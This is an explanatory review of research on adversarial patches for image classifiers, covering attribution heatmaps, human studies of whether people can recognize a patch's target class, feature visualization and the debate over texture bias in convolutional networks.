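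Real networks have such flat stretches. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) dimmed 30 ImageNet photographs step by step and compared an Inception network's activity at each step with its activity for the undimmed image. In the deepest layer, the two patterns pointed in almost exactly the same direction once the picture had more than 60% of its brightness. A strong patch may push the network onto such a stretch, where small changes to the patch have little effect. Unrestricted patches should be especially prone to this because their values are extreme, and by the sum measure they did attract far less activity than the others, at 0.15% or less.

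Steps towards the original class would also naturally fall on the original object. *Vax-a-Net* (2020) shows a "wallaby" patch on a photograph of a great white shark. In the same picture and the same network, a heatmap for "wallaby" lights up at the patch, while a heatmap for "shark" lights up on the shark's body. Karmon and colleagues' steps towards the original class are closer to the "shark" heatmap. Their steps away from the target class are a fairer test of what supports the wrong answer, and these still showed much of the activity outside the patch, but flat stretches are a problem for them too.

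Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids that problem by starting from a black picture and brightening it gradually to the real one. Pixel i gets the credit

(x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα

Here x is the picture, x' is the black picture, F is the network's output for the class, and α runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the full picture). The credits add up to F(x) − F(x'). In the one-line example, x now gets a credit of 1, because the method counts the part of the path where f is still rising.

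Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) applied this method to patches like Karmon and colleagues' in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They put a 50-by-50 "baseball" patch on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and Inception v3 labelled 747 of them "baseball". Most of the pixels with high credit were inside the patch. Blacking out the 0.4% of pixels with the most credit changed the label in 99.2% of these pictures, compared with about a third of ordinary photographs.

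This is stronger evidence than any map, because they changed the pixels and ran the network again. It also undercuts the claim of stealth, because a different way of assigning credit identifies the patch when applied to the same kind of patch and the same network. Hayes likewise found dense clusters around patches using guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that this method can miss causes in the same way as plain gradients.

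### Heatmaps of patched photographs

Grad-CAM, the most common kind of heatmap in this research, uses the coarse grid of features near the end of a network. It computes how strongly each feature at each position affects the logit of a chosen class, then averages over all positions to get one weight per feature. Each region's score is the weighted sum of its features, with negative sums set to zero. For a network built like ResNet-50, this score is exactly how much the region adds to the class's logit.

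Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, measured how much of this heat falls on a patch. They fitted a patch covering 8.2% of the picture to each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with a random target each time. The patch contained 76% of the target's heat in VGG19, 62% in ResNet-34 and 71% in DenseNet-121. These results are close to what Brown and colleagues' explanation predicts, which is that most of the evidence for the wrong class is in one small area.

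They then added a penalty for heat at the patch's position and ran the search again. In VGG19, the patch's share of the heat fell to 6.8%, slightly below its share of the image area, and the network still reported the target for 78% of photographs. In ResNet-34, the patch's share was 8.2% and the success rate was 90%. They argue that the cause must lie inside the patch, since the attacker changed nothing outside it, and that a heatmap that doesn't highlight the patch is therefore wrong.

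The Grad-CAM heatmap may still correctly show where the evidence for "soccer ball" ends up in the last layers. That need not be where the responsible pixels are, because a patch can create evidence in regions it doesn't cover.

This can happen without any attempt to hide the patch. Subramanya and colleagues also made ordinary universal patches for the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, against a network that its developers had trained to produce accurate heatmaps. The "tv" patch held 98% of the heat. The "potted plant" patch held only 1.1% but succeeded on 99% of pictures, and the "bus" patch held 0.0% but succeeded on 93%. Karmon and colleagues also observed that some patches barely register, in a quite different kind of map. In both cases, the result is better evidence about the map than about whether the patch matters.

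Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, report a similar result for faint patches fitted to single photographs. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell outside the patch in 54% to 81% of pictures, depending on the network. These patches work together with the photograph around them, so a hottest point outside the patch is less surprising than it is for a universal patch.

In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) built a defence that uses Grad-CAM to find suspicious regions, pastes them onto other pictures and counts how many labels change. They argue that a patch faint enough to escape the heatmap would no longer work on most pictures. Subramanya and colleagues' hidden universal patches are a counterexample, at least for their network. None of the 20 patches held more than 3.7% of the heat, and all succeeded on at least 84% of pictures except "cow", which succeeded on 34%.

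Occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and measures the change in the score, is cruder than any of these methods but seems more dependable. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks to give a wrong label whenever a particular small image was present, such as a smiley face that meant "bullfrog", and tested whether 16 attribution methods could locate it. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion also partly exposed Subramanya and colleagues' hidden patches, which covered about 8% of the image but received 32% of the heat in its heatmap.

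None of these maps identifies what a patch depicts. In *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023), Grad-CAM highlights patches that look like ordinary objects, but the network predicts a class other than the object shown. For Karmon and colleagues' patches, it would be more informative to cover the eyes, the fur or the outline one at a time and measure how far the target's score falls. Jha and colleagues came closest to this when they blacked out pixels inside a baseball patch, but they chose the pixels by attribution score and didn't record whether those pixels were part of anything a person would call stitching.

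## Whether people can tell which class a patch targets

Karmon and colleagues saw features such as fur and eyes in their patches, but they already knew which class each patch targeted. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed pictures from the same project to people who didn't know the target classes and asked them to guess.

### A choice between two labels

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, and told them about a machine that identifies pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. Each person saw 22 photographs, one at a time, each with a small patch in the bottom right corner, and had to pick the machine's answer from two labels. One was the label Inception v3 had given the photograph, and the other was chosen at random from the rest of the set. Five ImageNet photographs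 illustrated each label, so someone looking at a subway train with a "milk can" patch also saw five real milk cans.

The researchers excluded anyone who quit early or whose median response time was under a second, which left 195 people. Of these, 87% chose the machine's label more often than chance, and the group as a whole did so for each of the 22 pictures.

The patches were probably universal. The two targets that Zhou and Firestone mention, "jaguar" and "milk can", are both among the 14 for which Karmon and colleagues made universal patches, and Karmon and colleagues tested those patches in the bottom right corner. If they were universal, the 22 pictures covered at most 14 target classes, so the perfect score for pictures rests on fewer separate cases than the number of pictures suggests.

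Zhou and Firestone also left out weak patches, because they used only pictures that the network assigned to the target class with more than 75% confidence. The volcano and monitor patches seldom scored that high, at least in the version with valid pixel values. If the weak patches also look least like their targets, people would have done worse on a full set.

People saw the pictures at their original resolution unless they zoomed in, so the patch they were judging was only about 42 by 42 pixels. Larger copies might have been easier to recognize.

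The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) reanalyzes the raw data from all eight of Zhou and Firestone's experiments. It criticizes most of them but describes this result as solid. It objects, however, that some of the patches contain small images that look exactly like the target. People did best on a patch for "rock beauty", a tropical fish, and the blogger could see the fish in it. Such images are direct evidence of class imagery in patches, but they make the result less interesting as a test of whether people and networks see alike, since anyone would match a picture of a fish to the word for it.

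### How much agreement is that?

The 87% figure is the share of people who did better than chance, by any margin, not the share of answers that matched the machine's. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and found that, on average, 73.5% of answers for the patches matched the machine's, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A typical person therefore matched the machine on about 16 of the 22 pictures, while guessing would match it on 11.

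The other experiments show that the two measures can give very different results. Some used fooling images, which are full-picture patterns that an algorithm evolved until a network confidently assigned them to a class. Others used computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture, made by Athalye and colleagues' method.

| Pictures | Options | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
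|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | Machine's label and a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects | Machine's label and a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | All 48 labels in the set | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |

The 3D objects were almost as easy to decipher as the patches when measured by the share of people above chance, but much harder when measured by mean agreement. The difference between the two measures is most extreme in the last row. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses gets one right on average, so two matches are enough to count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who got exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded people would count as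 agreeing with the machine under these rules. None of the 335 people who took the two versions of this test matched the machine on at least half of the pictures.

Firestone reviewed this critique for the journal eLife, which published the reviews alongside the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. Comments that are evidently Firestone's compare the experiment to a trial of a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. The trial could measure how much weight the dieters lost on average, or how many of them lost any. If 95% lost some weight, the diet isn't totally ineffective, even if nobody lost much. Zhou and Firestone had set out to refute a similar claim, that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and counting people was a reasonable choice for that purpose. Dujmović and colleagues agreed that the two measures are suited to different questions and withdrew the phrase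 "statistically unsound".

No one in this dispute denies that people do better than chance at telling which class a patch targets. The mean is the better guide to how recognizable the patches are, because that depends on the degree of agreement.

People differed in how often they matched the machine. If all 195 had had the same 73.5% chance of matching it on each picture, about 99% of them would have scored above chance, instead of 87%. If a quarter had guessed throughout and the rest had matched the machine 81% of the time, the mean would have been about 73% and about 87% of people would have scored above chance, close to the real figures. Other mixtures would also fit, but it seems likely that a minority saw nothing useful in the patches or weren't trying, and that the rest did better than the mean.

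### Similar-looking alternatives

A random alternative makes the choice easier. Someone who sees only a patch of spotted fur can choose "jaguar" over "milk can" without recognizing a jaguar. To address this, Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label for the fooling images with the network's second-ranked label. For example, a golden blob that the network classified as a bagel had "pretzel" as the alternative. Mean agreement fell from 74.2% to 61.6%.

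Dujmović and colleagues thought that even this test was too easy, because the network was more than 99% confident in its first choice and its second choice might not tempt a person. For each of ten fooling images, they chose by eye three rival ImageNet classes that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the network classified an image containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. The rivals were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange line. A hundred people chose among the network's label and the three rivals for each image, and another hundred chose among the network's label and three random ones.

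People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternative labels were random, about twice the 25% expected by chance. When the alternatives were similar-looking, agreement was 28.5%, statistically above chance but barely. People had apparently been using a colour or a curve to rule out labels that didn't fit, and they had few other cues when every label fitted.

The reviewer objected that this was close to double-dipping, since the researchers had judged by eye which labels other people would prefer. That is a fair objection to treating 28.5% as a general measure of how well people understand these images. But both groups saw the same ten images, so the gap between the two conditions still shows how much a score depends on the alternatives.

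These were all whole-picture fooling images, so the result doesn't transfer directly to patches. A fooling image that shows a volcano as one orange curve may have fewer recognizable features of its class than a patch with eyes and fur. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with patches, although it would be easy to do. In such a test, the alternatives to "jaguar" would be other spotted things, and the alternatives to "milk can" would be other metal containers. People might confuse some of these even in small photographs, so the experiment would also need a group that sees photographs of jaguars and milk cans at 42 by 42 pixels.

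The closest thing to such a test is a study by Casper and colleagues, who trained networks to respond to planted triggers and then made images intended to reveal them. They used nine methods, including patches in the style of Brown and colleagues. For each method, 100 people tried to pick out the trigger from eight options chosen to be similar. This choice was harder than the one in Zhou and Firestone's experiment, but people had to identify the trigger rather than the target class. For example, one trigger was a fork, which made the classifier answer "cicada". A patch optimized for "cicada" should therefore show a fork, and the correct answer was "fork". Someone could get every answer right without seeing anything of the target class. Casper and colleagues also warn that people can find the answer by elimination, so a multiple-choice test can make a failed method look successful.

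Two studies from 2025 tested whether people notice patches or find them realistic. Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people with a background in machine learning pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair had been altered. The participants spotted an ordinary patch attack 94.5% of the time and the new, faint patches 4.2% of the time. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) collected ten yes-or-no ratings of whether each patch looked realistic. A patch can be obvious or realistic without hinting at its target, so neither study shows whether people can identify the target class.

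### The "knowable noise" conjecture

Zhou and Firestone suspected that their results reflected something general about attacks of this kind. Their "knowable noise" conjecture is that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class if it meets three conditions:

- The noise it produces is visible to a physical sensor, such as the human eye.
- The adversarial image is robust and transferable.
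- The system under attack recognizes a wide array of images as accurately as people do.

The conjecture describes only a tendency, so a few patches whose target class people can't recognize wouldn't refute it. It also explains why people can't see a gibbon in the well-known panda picture that a network classifies as a gibbon. The pattern added to that picture is too faint to see, and a small rotation usually undoes its effect, so the attack fails the first two conditions.

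Universal patches look like good candidates, but the ones Zhou and Firestone tested only partly meet the second condition, because Karmon and colleagues made them against a single network and describe them as specific to it. The toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, optimized against several networks, would be a better test. Zhou and Firestone remark that it "looks quite like a toaster" and suspect that people could decipher it, but they didn't test it.

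They did include the 3D objects, which were robust in that they fooled the network from several viewpoints. Mean agreement was only 59.6%, so robustness alone doesn't make the target easy to see. One likely reason is that the attacker could make only limited changes to the object's surface, and an orange that a network classifies as a power drill still looks like an orange. A patch replaces all the pixels in its square, which leaves more room for a visible picture of the target and removes anything in the square that would obscure it.

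Dujmović and colleagues tested transferability more directly. From 10,000 evolved fooling images, they selected 20 that at least nine out of ten networks assigned to the same class with high confidence. They asked 20 people to suggest labels for each image and used the suggestions to find rival ImageNet classes. This partly answers the objection about choosing rivals by eye. With random alternatives, people in the main experiment again did well above chance. With the rival labels, they did slightly worse than chance, so the rivals described the images better than the networks' labels did.

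The way the images were selected weakens this apparent evidence against the conjecture. Before the experiment, the first author checked the images and removed any that were simply examples of the class. That was sensible for a study of how people interpret misleading images. But under the conjecture, a transferable attack should often produce images that resemble the target, and the check removed the clearest cases. It would help to know how many images were removed.

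### More networks, more viewpoints

Before Zhou and Firestone proposed their conjecture, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) described a similar pattern in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*. They observed that images optimized for one network from one viewpoint usually look meaningless to people, while images optimized for several networks or viewpoints sometimes look like the target. Their examples are the toaster patch and a picture of a cat that has computer-like features and that a network labels as a computer from many angles. In their own series of pictures, a cat looks more like a dog as the image is altered to fool more networks.

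These are the researchers' own impressions, which they advise interpreting with caution. The altered cat may be getting closer to fooling people, or it may just be getting closer to a real picture of a dog, in which case a person who answers "dog" isn't being fooled. The distinction matters less for the toaster patch, because in either case the patch contains something that people associate with toasters.

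In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) report a measurement that fits this observation. For each of 200 photographs from 20 classes, they made faint patterns that lower a network's score for the correct class, then averaged the patterns across 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. They showed people the averaged patterns without the photographs and asked which of the 20 classes each belonged to. People were right 80.7% of the time, against a chance level of 5%.

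The patterns from a single network look like noise. Menn and colleagues didn't test people on these patterns, but a network they used as a stand-in for people labelled 5.5% of them correctly, compared with 56.0% of the averaged patterns. Averaging evidently brought out shapes that were too weak or incomplete to see in any one pattern.

However, people recognized the class of the original photograph, not a target class. An attack that only has to stop the network from classifying the image as "shark" can add a faint negative of the shark, and people saw such negatives. The experiment therefore supports the idea that combining networks makes a pattern more legible, but it doesn't show that combining them makes the target class in a patch more legible. Most of the 20 classes were also easy to tell apart, such as "pizza", "ambulance" and "giant panda".

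### Influence without recognition

People can also respond to a pattern without recognizing anything in it. Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. They showed the results to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each. In one condition, neither answer was correct. For example, a person might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attack's target class more than half of the time in all three groups of classes tested.

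Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two copies of the same photograph, altered towards different classes, and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. The smallest alteration changed each colour value by no more than 2 steps out of 255. With this alteration, people chose the copy altered towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, a small but statistically reliable effect. A network that hadn't been used to make the alterations chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

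Neither study used patches, but both suggest that people are somewhat sensitive to the cues that sway networks, even when nobody could point to a cat in the picture. This makes a forced choice harder to interpret, because a person might pick "milk can" over "jaguar" from a vague impression. Such impressions probably don't explain most of the 73.5% for patches, though, since faint patterns have much smaller effects and some of the patches visibly contain their target.

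### Naming a patch without a list

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people had recognized most of the images, in the sense of quickly and spontaneously matching them to something familiar. They thought people probably couldn't easily name the target without some idea of the options. They also distinguished between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier can't make this distinction because it has to pick the best label from its list, and the people in the experiment had to do the same.

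Their results therefore suggest that many patches contain enough class imagery for people to pick out the target when they have two labels and example photographs to compare. It is unknown whether people would pick it out from similar-looking classes, and there is no evidence yet that they could name it unprompted.

A simple experiment could test unprompted naming by showing people who had never heard of adversarial patches each patch alone, enlarged, and asking them to write down what it looks like. If many of them wrote "toaster" for the toaster patch, they couldn't have done so by knowing the answer or eliminating the alternatives. If they wrote "shiny metal" or "a car headlight", they would still be recognizing something in the patch, but it would be a material or part that toasters share with other objects.

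## Patches compared with feature visualizations and textures

Feature visualization uses nearly the same search as a patch attack. If the two searches produce the same kind of image, people can interpret a patch roughly as they would a visualization, and can misinterpret it in the same ways.

### Making a visualization

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explain the method in *Feature Visualization*, using an ImageNet classifier called InceptionV1. They choose a number inside the network to maximize. It can be the logit of a class, the activity of a single neuron, which responds to one place in the picture, or the activity of a channel, which is the same neuron repeated at every place. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels in 2,560 small gradient steps, the same kind of step a patch attack uses.

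When feature visualization optimizes an image without further constraints, the target activation rises but the image fills with fine noise that means nothing to people. Olah and colleagues think this noise is closely related to adversarial examples. They don't fully understand its cause, but it seems to come partly from layers that skip or pool pixels, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

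Olah and colleagues reduce noise mainly by changing the picture slightly before every optimization step. They shift it by up to 16 pixels, resize it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. This works for the same reason that averaging removes fragile patterns from a patch. One-pixel stripes that line up with the network's grid at one step are out of line at the next, but the network still responds to an eye or a wheel after a small shift. Building the picture from waves of different widths instead of separate pixels reduces the noise further.

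### The two objectives side by side

In the notation used earlier for patches, a visualization of class k solves

x̂ = argmax over x of E[ z_k(t(x)) ]

where x is the whole picture, t is a random transformation and z_k is the logit of the class. Like the patch search, this one keeps the network's weights fixed, changes only the image, and contains no description of what the class looks like. The differences are these:

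| | Visualization of a class | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the search can change | The whole picture | A small region |
| Surroundings | None | A different photograph at each step |
| Competing objects | None | Whatever the photograph shows |
| Quantity maximized | Usually the logit | The logarithm of the probability |
| Rotation | Up to 5 degrees | Up to 22.5 degrees for Pintor and colleagues' patches |

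The difference in the quantity maximized matters less than it may seem to. By the definition of softmax,

log Pr(k) = z_k − log Σ_j e^(z_j)

so a patch attack maximizes the same logit as a visualization, minus a term that grows when any class scores highly. The gradient of this expression, which determines each step of the search, is

∇ log Pr(k) = (1 − P_k) ∇z_k − Σ_(j≠k) P_j ∇z_j

where P_j is the current probability of class j. Each step pushes the target's logit up and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that class's probability.

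On a photograph of a banana, almost all of the downward push falls on "banana", and on the next photograph it may fall on "killer whale". These downward pushes should mostly average out across photographs, as with Karmon and colleagues' transferable patches, leaving the upward push for "toaster". The average step is therefore close to a step of feature visualization.

The background also has little effect on how the patch raises the toaster logit. In a network that adds up evidence from 49 regions, a patch mostly controls the regions it covers, so optimizing the patch maximizes the toaster evidence in those few regions. A class visualization maximizes it in all 49 and has room to repeat the object or spread it out. We should therefore expect a patch to look like a piece of a class visualization, with its evidence packed more tightly because it has to outweigh everything around it.

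The formula also predicts a difference late in the search. In the teaching notebook's example, the classifier gave the patched picture 98.35% for "toaster" and 1.43% for "lighter", so about 87% of the remaining downward push would fall on "lighter". If "lighter" comes second on most backgrounds because the patch itself looks a little like one, these pushes add up. The finished patch should then favour features that separate toasters from lighters, while a visualization of the toaster logit can include any feature that toasters have.

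Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximizing logits than by maximizing probabilities. The standard explanation is that a class's probability can also be raised by suppressing other classes, as described earlier, though they suggest that softmax may make the optimization harder. Either way, a patch trained to maximize a probability may be less legible than a visualization of the same class.

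### Patches built by hand from visualizations

If visualizations show what a network responds to, someone who studies them should be able to make a patch without optimization. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did this with ordinary photographs in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

An activation atlas is a map of visualizations. Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded how strongly the neurons of one layer responded at one random place in each photograph. They arranged the records on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, averaged the records in each cell, and visualized each average. They also estimated which classes each cell supports, so they could compare two classes and look for the cells that favour one over the other.

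They describe three such comparisons:

- **Snorkel and scuba diver.** On the "scuba diver" side they saw something round, shiny and metallic, which supports "steam locomotive" even more strongly. The network seems to use its locomotive detectors to find air tanks.
- **Grey whale and great white shark.** One cell on the "great white shark" side looked like a baseball. A small photograph of a baseball, pasted onto a picture of a grey whale, changed the answer to "great white shark". A larger one changed it to "baseball".
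- **Frying pan and wok.** The "wok" side included noodles, so they pasted noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan.

They tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the class it was meant to change. About two in five photographs were reclassified as the intended class, or about one in two when they chose the best corner and size. They also pasted in random noise to control for the effect of covering the original object. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports a success rate of 45% for the noodle patch and up to 93% for some others.

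These rates are surprisingly high, given that Casper and colleagues' photographs of the target class had almost no effect. The rates are probably high because Carter and colleagues chose pairs of similar classes. If a photograph of a frying pan gives "frying pan" a logit of 10 and "wok" a logit of 8, adding noodles that raise the "wok" logit by 3 would change the answer. A toaster patch has to work on a banana, a whale and a beach, where the "toaster" logit may be far below the highest one. Carter and colleagues write that optimized patches are "far more effective" than theirs. They tested their patches on only one network, and warn that not every pair of classes yields one.

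Some of the best evidence that people can learn something true from optimized images comes from Carter and colleagues, who saw noodles in a visualization, predicted that real noodles would make a "wok" classification more likely, and found that they often did.

Carter (2019), in a Google post also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, calls the baseball a shortcut, in which the network conflates red stitching with a shark's open mouth. Noodles are a shortcut in the sense used here, since they probably appear with woks more often than with frying pans in the training photographs, but baseballs presumably don't appear with sharks. The network has one detector that responds to both the stitching and the mouth, which look alike, so a person could correctly recognize a baseball in a "great white shark" patch and still be wrong about why it is there.

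### Texture

A small patch has plenty of room for textures such as fur or scales but little for the outline of a volcano. If classifiers recognize objects mainly by texture, that would help explain why small patches can fool them.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the type of network used in most patch experiments.) The researchers define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so many bottles side by side can be a texture even though one bottle is not. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories, and the researchers counted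 how often the answers matched the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares are calculated only from answers that matched one or the other. Both people and networks had trouble recognizing many of the images at all.

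A network's preference for texture over shape depends on its training. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue to the class. The network chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

They also tested BagNets, networks that process small windows of an image separately and then add up the evidence. With windows of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet's top five answers included the correct ImageNet label for 86.4% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, the figure was 70.0%. Karmon and colleagues' patches were 42 pixels wide, so a region of that size can hold a good deal of evidence about a class.

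### Building patches from class textures

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, made patches from textures directly. They ran ImageNet training photographs of each class through VGG19, used Grad-CAM to mask out irrelevant parts, and summarized what was left with Gram matrices. An entry of a Gram matrix is

G_ij = Σ_(x,y) F_i(x,y) × F_j(x,y)

where F_i(x,y) is how strongly detector i responds at position (x,y). Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which detectors respond together but not where. Yang and colleagues grouped the summaries into 30 clusters per class, then optimized an image from random noise to match each cluster. This gave them a dictionary of 30,000 textures.

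To attack a photograph, a program chose a texture of the target class, cut a square from it, pasted the square somewhere and checked the network's scores. It used the scores to improve its choices and could add up to ten squares. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran a similar search with rectangles of plain colour. They attacked four networks, none of which was VGG19:

| Patches | Target class reported | Average area covered |
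|---|---|---|
| Plain coloured rectangles | 25–28% | 14–19% |
| Textured squares, 2% of the picture each | 97–99% | about 8% |
| Textured squares, 4% each | over 99% | about 10% |
| Textured squares, 10% each | 100% | 15–17% |

Class textures clearly work well in patches, but these patches aren't universal. The program searched for new squares and positions for each photograph, querying the network thousands of times, so the result may depend partly on a lucky fit with the background. The plain rectangles are also a weak control because they have no pattern. A better control would run the same search with textures from the wrong class. If leopard texture makes the network answer "leopard", zebra texture should do much worse.

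Yang and colleagues expected a network trained on repainted photographs to resist the attack, since that training is meant to make it rely on shape. The textured squares fooled it almost as easily, with success rates of 96% to 100%. A network that prefers shape when shape and texture conflict may still respond to strong texture, or the textures may contain small shapes. A Gram matrix discards an eye's position in the picture, but it may keep the arrangement of lines that forms the eye, because some of the detectors respond to such arrangements.

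They also used Brown and colleagues' method to make patches for all 1,000 classes, using only VGG19. With these patches covering about 9% of the picture, VGG19 classified 98.2% of photographs as the target class, but the four other networks did so for at most 1.7%. A patch made against a single network can evidently depend heavily on that network's peculiarities. The texture dictionary also came from VGG19, but the texture attack could query the network it was attacking, while the optimized patches were made without querying the other four. The comparison therefore doesn't show that textures transfer between networks better than optimized patches do.

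### The dispute over texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that pictures of cats with elephant skin misled people about how networks work. It raises three objections. The "texture" in these pictures also carries colour and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, which favours texture in a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. Human participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

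Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy was left. To remove overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the parts of an object. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture and converted the pictures to grey to remove colour. The table shows accuracy as a share of what each network, or the 20 human participants, achieved on the original pictures:

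| Information removed | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Colour | 92% | 95% | almost 100% |

Removing texture barely hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance, while removing local shape hurt it severely. However, no treatment cleanly removes a single feature. Smoothing left about half of the fine variation by one of Burgert and colleagues' measures. Shuffling adds sharp edges between tiles, and the network never saw such edges in training.

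Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a 2018 image contained. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for cleaner textures they made. With the cleaner images, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. They also think that Burgert and colleagues didn't fully account for low-level texture. For their own test, they picked ten classes with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, so a score near 0.5 partly reflects that choice.

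The claim that these networks rely mainly on texture now looks too strong. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate versions of ResNet-50 tend to use both shape and texture better, which is hard to reconcile with a network that ignores either.

This matters less for patches, because Burgert and colleagues measured what a network needs to recognize an ordinary photograph, whereas a patch shows what is enough to change the network's answer. A network that normally recognizes leopards by their outline could still answer "leopard" when a small area contains an extreme amount of spotted fur. Their result does make it more plausible that patches contain small shapes as well as texture. The eyes and beaks that Karmon and colleagues saw are local shapes, and a baseball's stitching could count as shape or texture.

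Researchers could apply the same treatments to the patches themselves. They could smooth a "tree frog" patch, shuffle its tiles or turn it grey, then paste it back into the photographs and see which change weakens its effect on the classifier the most.

### When optimized images mislead

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the hand-designed constraints used to make feature visualizations look natural may introduce biases from outside the network. This is a weaker reason to distrust an ordinary patch, because its random shifts and rotations represent conditions under which it has to work and aren't meant to make it look natural.

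People can also focus on the wrong part of a legible image. In one of Olah and colleagues' examples, a visualization of a channel seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then optimized several visualizations together to differ from each other. Some had no eyes, and they shared mostly the texture of fur. One photograph that activated the channel showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The eyes that Karmon and colleagues saw in their patches could be incidental in the same way. Making deliberately different patches for the same target would help test this, because features that appear in all of them are more likely to be necessary.

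In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much people learn from feature visualizations. They showed ten people images that strongly or weakly activate a channel of InceptionV1, and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People were right 82% of the time when the examples were visualizations and 92% when they were ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than others.

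The photographs had an advantage, because the test pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues think this is fair, since visualizations are meant to explain how a network handles ordinary pictures. They also made the task easy by using test photographs from the two extremes, so 82% is probably close to the best that people can do with these visualizations. The result suggests that we can learn something about how a network recognizes real toasters from a toaster patch, but would probably learn more from the photographs it most confidently classifies as "toaster".

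Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a feature visualization can have nothing to do with how a network processes photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualization in progress. An output unit that responds to feathers, for example, still does so for photographs, but during visualization the circuit switches to a different unit, so the "feather" visualization shows a doughnut. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

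Such a circuit could make a patch's appearance misleading, but the patch's measured success rate would still be accurate. Suppose that a patch for "feather" shows a doughnut, and that pasting it into photographs makes the altered network classify them as "feather". The patch then reveals little about how the network recognizes real feathers, but anyone can measure how often it causes this mistake. A feature visualization doesn't come with a similar measurement on ordinary pictures.

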